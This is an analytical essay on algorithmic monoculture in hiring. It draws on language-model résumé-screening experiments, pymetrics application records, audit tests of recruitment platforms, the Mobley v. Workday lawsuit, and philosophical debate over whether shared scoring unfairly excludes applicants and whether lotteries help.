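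Gao and Jiang ran both procedures, the single step and the exchange, three times on 191 borderline résumés, adjusting the single-step cutoff so that both passed similar numbers. With GPT-5.5, 43 résumés passed every single-step run and 36 passed every run of the exchange, but only 24 passed both. With Claude, the numbers were 28, 20 and 12. The two procedures disagreed with each other far more than repeated runs of the same procedure did. The choice of procedure made little difference for strong résumés. GPT-5.5 passed 192 out of 200 in a single step and 186 after an exchange. Changing how a model is used therefore gives new chances mainly to applicants near the cutoff, and it is unclear whether those chances go to the right people.

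### Fit without hires

None of these experiments observed how well anyone did a job. Kim and colleagues measured true value by their own reading of the résumés. Bone and colleagues had no human ratings of fit, and measured how well applicants matched a vacancy with a small language model that compares the meaning of short texts. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) points out that earlier accuracy tests relied on human ratings or on overlap with past hires. If past recruiters overlooked good applicants, a model that repeats their mistakes scores well on such a test.

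Using a stronger language model as the judge wouldn't solve this. Kim and colleagues tried it on the leaderboard questions, which have known answers, and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes. The bias was often larger for models from the judge's own company. An employer that checked its screening software this way could mistake shared errors for accuracy.

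The simulated markets are also simpler than real ones. Every firm in Kim and colleagues' simulations advertises the same job and follows the model's ranking exactly, whereas real recruiters may overrule it or add an interview. The newest models in that study date from about the end of 2024, and the ten in Bone and colleagues' study are small enough to run on one graphics chip. The experiments can show that scores from different models are far from independent, but measuring how often a real applicant meets the same error twice requires records of real applications, such as those Bommasani and colleagues obtained from pymetrics.

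## Evidence from deployed hiring systems

The pymetrics records let researchers, for the first time, follow the same applicants across many employers that screen with algorithms. Bommasani and colleagues obtained 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Many of the employers were large firms in finance, professional services, manufacturing and technology. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential company information before publishing, but it couldn't edit or block their results.

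The scores come from the games described earlier, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5 and so were not recommended.

In the records, 84% of people applied for only one position that pymetrics screened, so they had no second decision that could match the first. Any effect of shared screening can appear only among the other 534,000 people.

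### How much repeated rejection to expect

For the five lenders, the independence baseline was the product of their refusal rates, and the same calculation works when the rates differ. If three positions reject 30%, 40% and 50% of their applicants, the baseline for someone who applies for all three is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. Bommasani and colleagues explain this baseline as how often three different people would all be rejected if each applied for one of the positions.

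At the average pymetrics rejection rate of 41.8%, the baseline chance that someone who applies for four positions is rejected for all of them is 0.418⁴, or about 3%. In the records, 10% of such applicants got no recommendation. For ten positions, the baseline is about 0.02% and the observed rate was 4%. Bommasani and colleagues calculate their baseline from each position's rejection rate, so it differs somewhat from these round figures, but the observed rate was significantly higher for every number of applications.

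Only 522 applicants applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4% who got no recommendation are about 21 people. The figure for four applications is much more reliable, since 35,712 people applied for exactly four positions and about 3,600 of them got no recommendation. Both figures count positions, and some applicants may have applied to the same employer several times, so the rates are not quite rates of rejection by every employer.

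Applying more widely reduced systemic rejection less than it would have if decisions were unrelated. Between four and ten applications, the rate fell by about 14% with each extra application, compared with 58% under that baseline.

### Shared models and shared games

Identical models explain little of this. The 42 models that served more than one company linked only 142 of the 12,090 possible pairs of employers, about 1.2%. Bommasani and colleagues also report that very few applicants applied to two employers that used the same model. Nearly all the excess must come from different models that used the same game results and weighted them similarly.

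Most hiring data cannot show whether these applicants would have fared better by applying for other jobs, because nobody knows what an employer would have decided about a person who never applied. But a pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results, so the researchers could have the company run models on people who had not applied for the jobs those models screen for. They drew 1,000 applicants at random and got results for 939 of them on 495 models.

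At least one model recommended every one of the 939. The least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models, or 11%.

Nobody applies for every job a vendor screens, and many of the 495 models were for jobs in other countries or occupations. Bommasani and colleagues therefore built a smaller set for each applicant, containing every model that had scored the applicant and every model that had scored anyone else scored by one of those models. Applicants had been scored by 1.23 models on average, and these sets averaged 145. The researchers then drew models at random from each applicant's set and measured how often all of them rejected the applicant. This rate first fell below 0.1% at 25 models, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

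A rate of 0.1% among 939 people is less than one person, so the figure of 25 depends on the applicants with the worst odds. The applicant whom 11% of the 495 models recommended would have about a one-in-three chance of getting no recommendation from ten models chosen at random. With 25 models, that chance would still be about 6%. An applicant with average odds needs only a few applications.

The simulation shows that no one in the sample was blacklisted across all of the vendor's clients. It also supports the theoretical prediction that partly shared scores reduce the benefit of extra applications but don't eliminate it.

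### Accurate judges would also exceed the baseline

Bommasani and colleagues take the excess over the baseline as evidence that dependence on one vendor makes outcomes more alike. But the baseline treats all applicants for a position as interchangeable. The five lenders exceeded it even though their errors were unrelated, because they were judging the same borrowers. If 156 employers all wanted the same qualities and measured them without error, every applicant in the bottom 41.8% would be rejected everywhere, which is about fourteen times the baseline for four applications.

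A simple account in which some people are easier to recommend than others comes fairly close to the pymetrics figures, without any further link between the models. In this account, each applicant has a personal rejection rate, and every model decides independently given that rate. The rates average 41.8% and follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If their standard deviation is about 23 percentage points, 10% of people with four applications are rejected everywhere, as in the records. The same distribution predicts that 2.5% of people with ten applications are rejected everywhere, or 13 of the 522, while the records show about 21.

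In the paper on measuring monoculture, Jo proves more generally that any pattern of agreement between models can come from models that decide independently, provided that each item (here, each applicant) may have its own probability of success with each model. Rejection records alone therefore cannot prove that models depend on one another. The analyst first has to decide how much variation between applicants is reasonable.

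But a personal rejection rate doesn't show why an applicant was rejected. An applicant may do badly on 495 models because they would do badly in most of the jobs, or because the games mismeasured them. They may have had a headache on the day they played, or popping virtual balloons may be a poor measure of how they take risks. In the second case, the models share the same error, which affects the applicant's results with every client for 330 days.

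When Jo's sample contained only OpenAI's language models, their answers seemed unrelated because the analysis attributed their common mistakes to hard questions. The correlation appeared once the sample included models from other companies. Similarly, if every judge of an applicant uses the same games, a person whom the games underrate looks exactly like a weak applicant. Judgments of the same people by other vendors or by interviewers would help distinguish the two.

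It would also be useful to compare people whose old game results carried over to a new application with people who had to play again because more than 330 days had passed. If outcomes were much less alike after replaying, part of the excess would have to come from errors in the first round, though some people's abilities also change in a year.

The most direct evidence would be how rejected applicants perform at work. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no outside measure of applicants' quality, so they can't tell whether the people who failed everywhere would have been good at the jobs. They also don't know how accurate the models are. One of them, Sarah Bana, suggests in an interview, Smith's *Q&A* (2026), that employers let a random subset of applicants past the first stage and see how they do. Employers that did this would learn how many good applicants their filters reject,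 a number missing from nearly every argument about monoculture.

### The comparison with fictitious résumés

Bommasani and colleagues defend the baseline with data from another study. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021, and recorded which ones led the employer to get in touch. Some of these companies used screening software and others didn't, and they probably had different vendors. Here the baseline fitted well:

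| Applications by one "applicant" | Number of such applicants | No reply from any employer | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 318 | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 124 | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 16 | 405 | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The difference between the two columns over the whole range was not statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

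The design of the résumé study makes this conclusion much weaker than it looks. Kline and co-authors wanted to measure discrimination, so they gave their invented applicants résumés that would appeal about equally to employers. The study therefore had no weak applicants for all the employers to reject. A sample of real people would include some, and human recruiters working independently would reject many of them repeatedly.

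Each "applicant" in the table may also combine several different résumés. The original study generally didn't send the same résumé to more than one employer. Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés as belonging to the same person if they matched on characteristics such as name, sex, race and whether the person was over 40, even if everything else differed. If one employer underrated a résumé because of a particular phrase or job history, other employers generally didn't see that résumé and so couldn't repeat the error. The results might therefore have stayed near the baseline even if all 108 companies had bought their software from one vendor.

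The comparison shows only that employers' responses to the characteristics the study varied, such as race and age, weren't strong or uniform enough to get many invented applicants rejected everywhere. The two data sets also differ in the kind of decision and in the jobs. Employers contacted about a quarter of the invented applicants, while the games passed more than half of the real ones, and the résumé study covered only entry-level jobs.

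A fair test would follow real people who applied both to the vendor's clients and to employers that don't use the vendor. If the other employers rejected the same people just as consistently, the vendor would not be to blame.

### From a recommendation to a job

The records end at the recommendation, so Bommasani and colleagues don't know whom the employers interviewed or hired. They treat "not recommended" as a rejection because a position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read. Clients also used the scores differently. Some wanted the recommended group split in two, which made three grades, shown in red, yellow and green, and others had five tiers.

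An earlier study of smaller applicant pools found that recruiters short-listed between 18% and 31% of candidates ranked in the bottom half. If recruiters had considered even 20% of the applications pymetrics rejected, independently for each application, the share of people with four applications whom nobody considered would have fallen from 10% to about 4%. Such exceptions are probably rarer at the volumes pymetrics handled, but their number is unknown.

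If 58% of 2,404 applicants are recommended, about 1,400 people are still competing for the position. Unless it had a great many openings, later stages must have turned away most of them, and those stages may be more or less alike across employers. Someone who never gets a recommendation has almost no chance at these employers, but the records are not enough to determine how much of anyone's unemployment comes from that first filter. With a fixed number of openings, each person the games exclude also leaves a place for someone else.

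Bommasani and colleagues point out that the sample covers only one vendor and that games may behave differently from software that reads résumés. Reusing a game result for 330 days is a particularly strong form of sharing, because applicants can't rewrite the result as they could a résumé.

### Differences between racial groups

Under US guidelines, a selection procedure has an *adverse impact* on a group if the group's pass rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is too large to be chance. Across all positions combined, pymetrics's models had no adverse impact by this definition. They recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants, so the lowest rate was 90% of the highest.

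However, the guidelines apply to each job separately. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If these applicants had succeeded at the rate of the most successful group, roughly 40,000 more of their applications would have gone through. About 60% of applicants didn't report their race, and the researchers expect the true extent of adverse impact to be larger.

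The effect arose even though the models never received a name, photograph or stated race, and the company tried to remove such gaps from each model. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. Each model also learned from a client's current employees, who may not have been diverse.

Stanford HAI's article on the study claims that the tools "increase racial bias". The data don't support "increase", because they don't show whom these employers would have chosen without the games. Bana herself told Smith that the paper has no causal evidence.

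These gaps were large at some positions and absent at most. That pattern looks more like separate faults in particular models than the danger a shared score poses in theory, where one model underrates a group at every employer. A Black applicant scored by one of the faulty models could do better by applying for a different position, if they had any way of knowing which models were faulty.

### How many employers really share a score

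The best-known evidence of concentration is customer counts. HireVue's clients include Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies. Workday, whose software runs the application process for many large employers, has more than 11,500 customer organisations. Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* reports that Workday told the court, in a lawsuit over that software, that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through it in the period at issue.

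A vendor's customer list exaggerates how many employers share a score, because an employer can collect applications through the vendor's system without using its algorithms to judge them. Workday's court filings of November 2026 contain rare data on this difference. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that fewer than one in five of the employers to which the plaintiffs had applied had switched on one of the disputed AI features (112 had and nearly 500 had not). Workday also says that two different companies built the three features on different data, and that each customer configures them for itself.

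The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found in *How are employers automating their recruitment processes?* that employers using automated recruitment tools mostly used them for jobs with many applicants and for graduates or people early in their careers, whose CVs contain little information. A person seeking a first job is therefore more likely to encounter the same vendor repeatedly than someone with twenty years of experience, and has fewer other ways to show their ability.

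Even two employers that use the same feature may get different scores. Early in 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and published the results as *Humanless Resources?* (2026). Two of its staff wrote honest CVs, one for a legal officer's job and one for a technologist's. The group posted ten identical advertisements for each job and submitted the same CV to all ten. The scores on Talenteria, out of 10, varied:

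| CV | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal officer | 5.5 | 7.23 |
| Technologist | 1.9 | 3.3 |

On Manatal, eight of the ten technologist applications scored 28%. A CV written by ChatGPT for the same job got 55% on some attempts and 78% on others. Talenteria's automated video interviewer gave the same scripted answers scores between 4.9 and 6.0.

Two of the legal officer's ten scores on Talenteria were below 6, the rejection threshold that Privacy International set in a later round. If two employers used this system with that threshold and each submission got a fresh score, both would reject this applicant about 4% of the time. If the second employer received the first one's score, both would reject the applicant 20% of the time. So the randomness gives this applicant something like the second chance that separate scores provide. It doesn't help the technologist, whose best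 score is far below the threshold. Like the scores in Ali and Shorrer's model of partial sharing, Talenteria's scores have one part that stays the same and another that changes with each submission.

Talenteria can give identical applications different scores, whereas pymetrics always gave the same games the same score on a given model. Privacy International reasonably objects that identical applications should get identical results. But if a vendor met this objection by fixing each applicant's score, any error in that score would be repeated for every client.

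The test was small, with ten scores for each CV in each round, and used free trial accounts. Its *Technical Annex* (2026) shows that one employer account posted all the listings with the same description. Real employers write their own advertisements and set their own criteria, which would add to the differences between scores. The sorting feature also malfunctioned, leaving some applications in no folder. Talenteria (2026) replied that automated assessment of CVs may vary somewhat and that qualified human reviewers vary too. It has since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5, so the size of the variation may have changed. Manatal didn't reply.

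### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known complaint of being rejected everywhere comes from Derek Mobley, who sued Workday in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in 2023. Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and been rejected every time. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Four others, all over 40, say they sent hundreds of applications through the system and almost never got an interview. These allegations appear in the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

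The case is linked to the pymetrics study because Mobley's complaint alleges that Workday's screening tools include pymetrics assessments. Workday says the tool in question only connects employers to other companies' products.

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The standard at that stage was low, close to asking whether the allegations were plausible, and the ruling meant only that those applicants would be told about the case. Lin reasoned that they all shared one question, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages older applicants, even if employers weigh its recommendations differently. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

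In June 2026, Lin let claims under California's discrimination law go ahead and dismissed some others, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. HR Dive reports that she also revived a disability claim by an applicant with asthma who had survived cancer. Law360 (2026) reports that Workday need not hand over its own bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege covers them, which limits what others can learn from the case.

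The plaintiffs are now seeking to represent classes of applicants, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in September in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age group as well. Workday argues that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them, that employers made the decisions, and that the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

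Whether a run of 100 rejections suggests that something is wrong depends heavily on the benchmark. At the rate Axios reports, about one hire per 291 applications, someone with average odds would get no job from 100 applications 71% of the time. At the early 2021 rate of about one per 100, it would be 37% of the time, so this kind of rejection is ordinary. But employers contacted about a quarter of the invented applicants in the résumé study, and at that rate 100 applications would practically never go without a single reply. The four other plaintiffs' reports of hundreds of applications with hardly an interview are therefore more striking than Mobley's lack of a job offer, though their résumés, unlike those in the study, were not designed to appeal to employers.

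People who join a lawsuit are also not a random sample of applicants. Many of the people behind the 1.1 billion rejected applications will have had long runs of rejections for all sorts of reasons, and they are the ones with cause to sue. The case shows that people are rejected everywhere and blame a shared system for it, but no ruling so far has decided how often a shared system is the cause.

Workday's strongest argument is that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that hadn't. The pymetrics data don't allow this kind of comparison. If the pattern held up after adjusting for the kinds of jobs involved, it would suggest that the AI features made little difference to these applicants. For now it is Workday's reading of the plaintiffs' statements, and Bot Mutiny notes that the filings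 don't show whether the software scored any particular applicant.

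## Is it unfair to be rejected everywhere by the same model?

If the people suing Workday could prove that one model had caused all their rejections, a court would then ask whether the model put older, Black or disabled applicants at a disadvantage. But could the rejections be unfair even if it didn't? Kathleen Creel, a philosopher at Northeastern University, asked in the abstract of a talk for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025) whether it is unfair to let one system's quirks shut a few people out of important opportunities, and whether the answer depends on a link between those quirks and bias.

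Cathy O'Neil tells the story of Kyle Behm in a book on the harms of algorithms. As 99% Invisible retells it, Behm took time off from college for mental health treatment and then applied for a part-time job at a supermarket chain. The chain gave him a personality test and didn't interview him. A friend who worked there told him the test result was a deciding factor. According to ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?*, seven companies rejected Behm, who had bipolar disorder, after he applied online for hourly jobs in 2012. His father, a lawyer, filed charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against workplace discrimination. The agency added the complaints against two of the companies, Kroger and PetSmart, to an existing investigation.

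Seven rejections are weak evidence of unfairness by themselves. If employers contact one applicant in four, as they did in the study with invented résumés, 13% of people who send seven applications will hear nothing back. The friend's account is better evidence because it suggests that a test may have counted a disability against Behm, which would be wrong even at a single supermarket. Critics of monoculture argue that repeating the same result at many companies is a further wrong.

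### Why repetition might be wrong in itself

Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made this argument in 2022. They began by conceding that an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces hires badly but wrongs nobody, because applicants have no right to make employers pursue their own interests efficiently. An employer does wrong applicants by breaking a promise about its criteria or by discriminating on grounds such as race, but the arbitrariness of the criteria is not what makes those acts wrong.

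Creel and Hellman object to an arbitrary rule when it operates across a whole sector. Models can learn such rules by accident. One model that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans had learned to spot the word PORTABLE, which the ambulance's scanner stamped on its images. People with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance. If hiring models learn similar accidental rules from the same data, they will reject the same people everywhere. Shutting someone out of most jobs or loans limits their life so much that it needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule provides none. An accurate rule at least serves the employers, but Creel and Hellman think this may not be enough to justify severe exclusion.

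Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, reach a similar conclusion from Joseph Fishkin's theory of equal opportunity. Fishkin uses the term *bottleneck* for a narrow point that people must get through to reach opportunities. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects, and on how strictly it bars those who fail. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, warriors get everything worth having, and a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes one. Even if the contest were fair and every child had the same training, children with other talents would have no way to succeed. Jain and colleagues argue that severe bottlenecks need loosening even when they are accurate and well justified.

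They don't think this necessarily requires more vendors. They imagine a society in which one algorithm controls all opportunities but rewards a different 99% of people each year. Nearly everyone there has repeated chances. A society with many models that all favour the same small group would be worse. By this standard, employers who buy language models from different companies have achieved little if the models reject the same people.

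Creel has since defended the objection in an unpublished manuscript, which Hedden and Raghavan describe. She relies on *contractualism*, T. M. Scanlon's theory that, roughly, an arrangement is wrong if the people it burdens could reasonably reject it. According to Creel, people excluded by a shared model could reasonably reject the system if a feasible and cheap alternative would reduce exclusion instead of just moving it to other people. Her preferred alternative is for each firm to add randomness to its own screening.

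### Reducing exclusion or moving it

If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however employers score applicants. Hedden and Raghavan use this point against the critics in general, but it is especially damaging to Creel's argument. If exclusion means having no job, every alternative excludes other people instead, and they could object as well.

Creel could answer that their objections would be weaker. In the earlier market with 25 employers, an applicant better than 80% of the field has a one-in-five chance of no job under a shared score and almost none under separate scores. If merit gives people a claim to a job, this applicant can reasonably complain about the shared score. An applicant better than only 40% of the field would instead complain about separate scores, which take away a 40% chance of a job. If claims also rest on need, it is not obvious whose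 complaint is stronger. Contractualism therefore gives an argument against shared scores only when combined with a view about what entitles people to jobs.

Hedden and Raghavan extend their reply to lending because, they argue, creditors have a roughly fixed amount to lend. This is less convincing for a lender that accepts every applicant who scores above a threshold. Separate scores do reduce exclusion among such lenders, as the earlier example with five of them showed, and Creel's argument requires that reduction.

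Hedden and Raghavan accept that the reply fails where several decision-makers can choose the same person. If every film award used the same ranking, one actor would win them all, although they expect the organisers would start choosing differently to stay relevant.

### Does a human reading matter?

Job applications also have a stage where several employers can choose the same person, because ten recruiters can all read the same résumé. Creel counts applicants as having had a chance at a job only if the model passes them on to a human. Hedden and Raghavan reply that applicants the model rejects still had a chance before the screening, just as a team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the championship when the season began. They think a human reading does most applicants little good unless it changes who gets the job, especially if they never learn of the reading. They grant that getting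 past the screen can encourage applicants and give them practice at interviews, and that being considered might be good in itself.

This reply is strong for applicants whom a human would also have rejected. But a recruiter's errors are at least partly unrelated to the model's, so having a person read an application sometimes changes who gets the job. Ada, whose shared score was just below the cutoff, needs only one employer to read her application and notice the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan leave this possibility out by studying a market in which algorithms make every hiring decision. They reason that if the most extreme form of monoculture is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too. Their extreme case shows that the number of people without a job stays the same, but it can't show how much applicants lose when a model screens out their applications before a person who might have corrected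 the error can read them.

The number of applicants whose applications recruiters read can also vary, even when the number of positions is fixed. As with interviews in Baek and colleagues' model, more applicants get read if employers don't all pick the same top scorers. This part of the critics' concern still holds, but how much it matters depends on how carefully recruiters read. With as many applications per position as pymetrics handled, a recruiter might spend only a few seconds on each one.

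### When whole groups lose

The critics also worry that a shared model could shut out a whole social group. They reason that one model is more likely than 90 separate models to rank all of the group's members at the bottom. Hedden and Raghavan answer that separate models can also leave people rejected everywhere, even people who aren't at the bottom of any list. Someone whom all 90 models rank second can go without a job if each model ranks a different person first.

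They conclude that the comparison depends on what we know about the models' biases. Suppose that two employers hire one person each from four applicants. Ada and Ben belong to one group, and Carla and Dan to another. The table shows how often both jobs go to the same group:

| What we know about the models | Shared ranking | Separate rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings are random | 33% | 33% |
| Every model ranks one whole group above the other, and each group is equally likely to come first | 100% | 50% |
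| Every model has one member of each group in its top two | 0% | 25% |
| Every model ranks the same group first | 100% | 100% |

Separate rankings protect groups if models have strong biases in different directions, but do harm if no model is strongly biased. Hedden and Raghavan say that none of their scenarios is obviously more realistic than the others. The evidence on language models is closest to a weak version of the last row, since all ten post-trained models in Bone and colleagues' experiment chose older applicants less often. Older applicants would therefore gain little if employers chose different models from those ten. The racial gaps in the pymetrics models, by contrast, varied between positions.

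A shared model may also make bias easier to find and remove, because hiring then follows directly from one ranking. This helps only if someone outside the company can see the ranking, and the court in the Workday case has let the company keep its own bias tests confidential.

### Do unequal applicants deserve a chance?

Another version of the objection is about people's chances before anyone knows the outcome. The philosopher John Broome holds that if two people have equally strong claims to something they can't share, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. If one claim is slightly stronger, he thinks the weaker claimant should still have some chance, and he proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply this to two patients who need the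 same kidney, with survival probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Always choosing the first patient gives the second no chance because of a 0.02 difference. The paper also argues that nobody can predict claims so precisely, and that a rule that always follows the prediction repeats the same mistakes.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that job applicants differ in merit, and that fairness may simply require giving the job to the strongest. They note that Broome calls the contrary view plausible but gives no argument for it. They also argue that monoculture might come closer to fair chances even if Broome is right. Suppose fair chances for two applicants are 90% and 10%. A system that is certain to hire the stronger one gives them 100% and 0%, which is closer to fair than 50% each.

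The example depends on how much the applicants differ in merit. If their fair chances were 60% and 40%, an even split would be closer to fair than a certain outcome, even if the system chose the stronger applicant. Certainty is closer to fair only when the stronger applicant's fair chance is above 75%. Hedden and Raghavan's reply is therefore good for applicants of very different merit but weak for near-equals, because a single cutoff separates them just as sharply.

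If random error counts as a chance, a shared score can satisfy Broome's account of fairness better than separate scores do, which is a further problem for the critics. In the market with 25 employers, an applicant's chance of a job under the shared score equals their true value, as it would in a lottery weighted by merit. Under separate scores, almost everyone in the lower half has no chance.

But unlike bad luck in a school lottery, a model's error may result from something about the applicant and recur each time they apply. Jain and colleagues ask for a new draw by each decision-maker, and applicants don't get one when decision-makers share the same error.

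### Exclusion that lasts for years

How much recurrence matters becomes clear if everyone has to find a new job every year. The next table uses the same market and shows the chance of having no job for five years in a row:

| True value | Shared score, new error each year | Shared score, same error each year | 25 separate scores, new errors each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1% | 40% | nearly 0% |
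| 0.8 | 0.03% | 20% | nearly 0% |

A shared score with new errors each year spreads joblessness more evenly than separate scores do. Hedden and Raghavan argue more generally that a system that combines many assessments is more accurate, and that accurate systems tend to choose the same people again. They also show that separate rankings can leave the same person without a job even when every ranking changes. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C. If both reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, and B is still without a job.

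If the shared score's errors persist, however, one applicant in five with a true value of 0.8 never gets a job. Hedden and Raghavan think such persistence is implausible in a good algorithm, which would consider new qualifications and recent performance at work. But applicants whom the model has kept out of work have no recent performance to show. If the updated model rewards recent performance, one bad score can lead to several, even after the original error has gone. Jain and colleagues use the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson's term *patterned inequality* for the wider pattern in which getting one opportunity makes the next more likely. A vendor could reduce the risk by not counting employment gaps against applicants, or by retesting them. Hedden and Raghavan's reply is persuasive only for systems that give rejected people new evidence to offer.

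### Effort, gaming and extra applications

People should also be able to improve their prospects by their own efforts. A rejected applicant can rewrite the application and practise for interviews, but neither helps if the next employer reuses the first one's score. Hedden and Raghavan consider this a caricature of monoculture, since a shared model can respond to education and other things that applicants can change. But it is partly accurate, because pymetrics did carry game results forward for 330 days. The objection therefore applies to particular design choices, such as how long a score lasts and whether applicants can retake the test, and vendors can change these while keeping a shared model.

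Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that it is always desirable for separate scores to let people improve their chances by applying more, since wealthier people can usually afford more applications. But they acknowledge that unemployed people may have more time and motivation to apply. Rewarding persistence favours wealthier people mainly when each application is expensive, and online job applications seldom are.

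A shared model may also encourage *gaming*, which means raising a score without becoming a better candidate. Suppose coaching adds 10 points on one test and nothing on any other, while real improvement adds 3 points on every test. If all employers use the coached test, coaching adds 10 points everywhere. If five employers each use a different test, coaching adds 10 points at one of them, while improvement adds 3 at all five. Hedden and Raghavan point out that applicants may still do best by gaming one employer's test, since they need only one job. If every employer used the average of the five tests, coaching on one test would add 2 points and improvement would add 3, so improvement would raise an applicant's score more.

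Applicants are more tempted to game a test when it is easy to do. In Privacy International's trial of the Manatal platform, a CV written by ChatGPT scored two to three times as high as most of the honest ones. If every employer relied on that score, honest applicants would lose out everywhere to people using the same trick.

Sharing can also change which applicants have an advantage. Hedden and Raghavan imagine that half of all colleges accept only the SAT and half only the ACT. A student with the time and money to prepare for both tests can apply to every college, while others must choose. If every college accepted either test, a student who prepared for one could apply anywhere, and the student who prepared for both would lose that advantage. This kind of sharing helps people with fewer resources by letting applicants choose how to show their ability, which a single personality test for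 every hourly job does not do.

### What the remedies cost

Jain and colleagues recommend randomising part of the selection. The philosopher Brad Hooker argued against Broome that a lottery is unfair when claims are very unequal, so Jain and colleagues confine most of their lotteries to people near the cutoff. If there are places for a quarter of applicants, for example, the top eighth are accepted outright, and the next quarter enter a lottery for the remaining half of the places.

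In their simulations, the lottery lowered the expected success rate of the people chosen by less than 5 percentage points. When most applicants were of middling strength and there were more than two decision-makers, a loss of about 2% cut systemic rejection by more than 20%. They also tested the lottery on Swiss records of unemployed people, aiming to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. The best predictions identified such people only 63% of the time, and the lottery lowered this by 0.8%.

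The lottery works better if it focuses on people whose predictions are unstable. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on random halves of the data. People whom every model put in the top quarter got places, and everyone else's chance depended on how many models had put them there. With one type of model, this randomised 32% of the places and lowered the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%. Randomising the same share of places near the cutoff would have lowered it to 63.7%.

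Employers might lose even less than this, because the simulations leave out the gain described earlier from hiring good applicants whom rivals using the same score have overlooked. Applicants slightly above the cutoff lose a guaranteed place, and everyone near it must now apply several times to benefit from the new draws.

The lottery near the cutoff does little for people whom the model has badly misjudged. Suppose ten employers use the same score and each interviews a quarter of the applicants. Without a lottery, 75% of applicants get no interview. If each employer holds its own lottery of the kind described, about 62.5% still get none. Someone who scored better than 70% of applicants is almost certain to get at least one interview, but the lotteries don't help someone who scored better than only 60%. If a test put Behm far below the cutoff, a lottery among the near misses would not have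 helped him. The lottery based on 11 models could help such a person only if the models gave him different results, which is unlikely if they all learned the same mistake from the same data.

Creel and Hellman would also make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector. Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of passing any vendor's model and applies to ten employers. If five vendors with unrelated models each served two of the employers, instead of one vendor serving all ten, her chance of an offer would rise from 20% to 67%, until employers raised their cutoffs. The real gain would be smaller, since models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. A limit would also force some employers to give up the vendor they think most accurate, and applicants would have to take more tests.

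A limit on customers might also be poorly targeted, since many of Workday's customers have never switched on the disputed AI features. *Algorithmic Pluralism* proposes a narrower use of competition law, in which the US Federal Trade Commission would consider stepping in if direct competitors used the same hiring algorithm. As a precedent, the paper cites lawsuits that accuse landlords of fixing rents through shared software.

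Audits across employers take away some of applicants' privacy and give employers some paperwork, but they don't require anyone to hire differently. The paper proposes that the EEOC collect data on who is rejected across a whole sector, because one firm can't see its rivals' decisions. A firm may see little harm in a model that marks down applicants for gaps in employment, without knowing that every other firm's model also marks down people who stopped work to look after children.

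Outsiders can't do this job well. Researchers for Upturn's *Essential Work* applied once to each of 15 large employers of hourly workers, so they could learn which tests applicants faced but not whom the tests rejected. Bommasani and colleagues had access to the pymetrics data only until the end of 2025, and they want policymakers to create new routes for independent research.

The law doesn't yet require audits of this kind. US guidelines on discrimination apply to each job separately, and an employer can keep a procedure that harms a protected group by showing that the procedure is a business necessity. The EU's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, but an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

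An audit that records only rejections would also not show how many of the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well, and the pymetrics records don't show this either. Lotteries near the cutoff, which resemble Bana's proposal to let a random subset of applicants through, could provide part of the missing evidence. If applicants admitted by lottery did as well as those just above the cutoff, employers would learn that the cutoff had been separating equally capable people.
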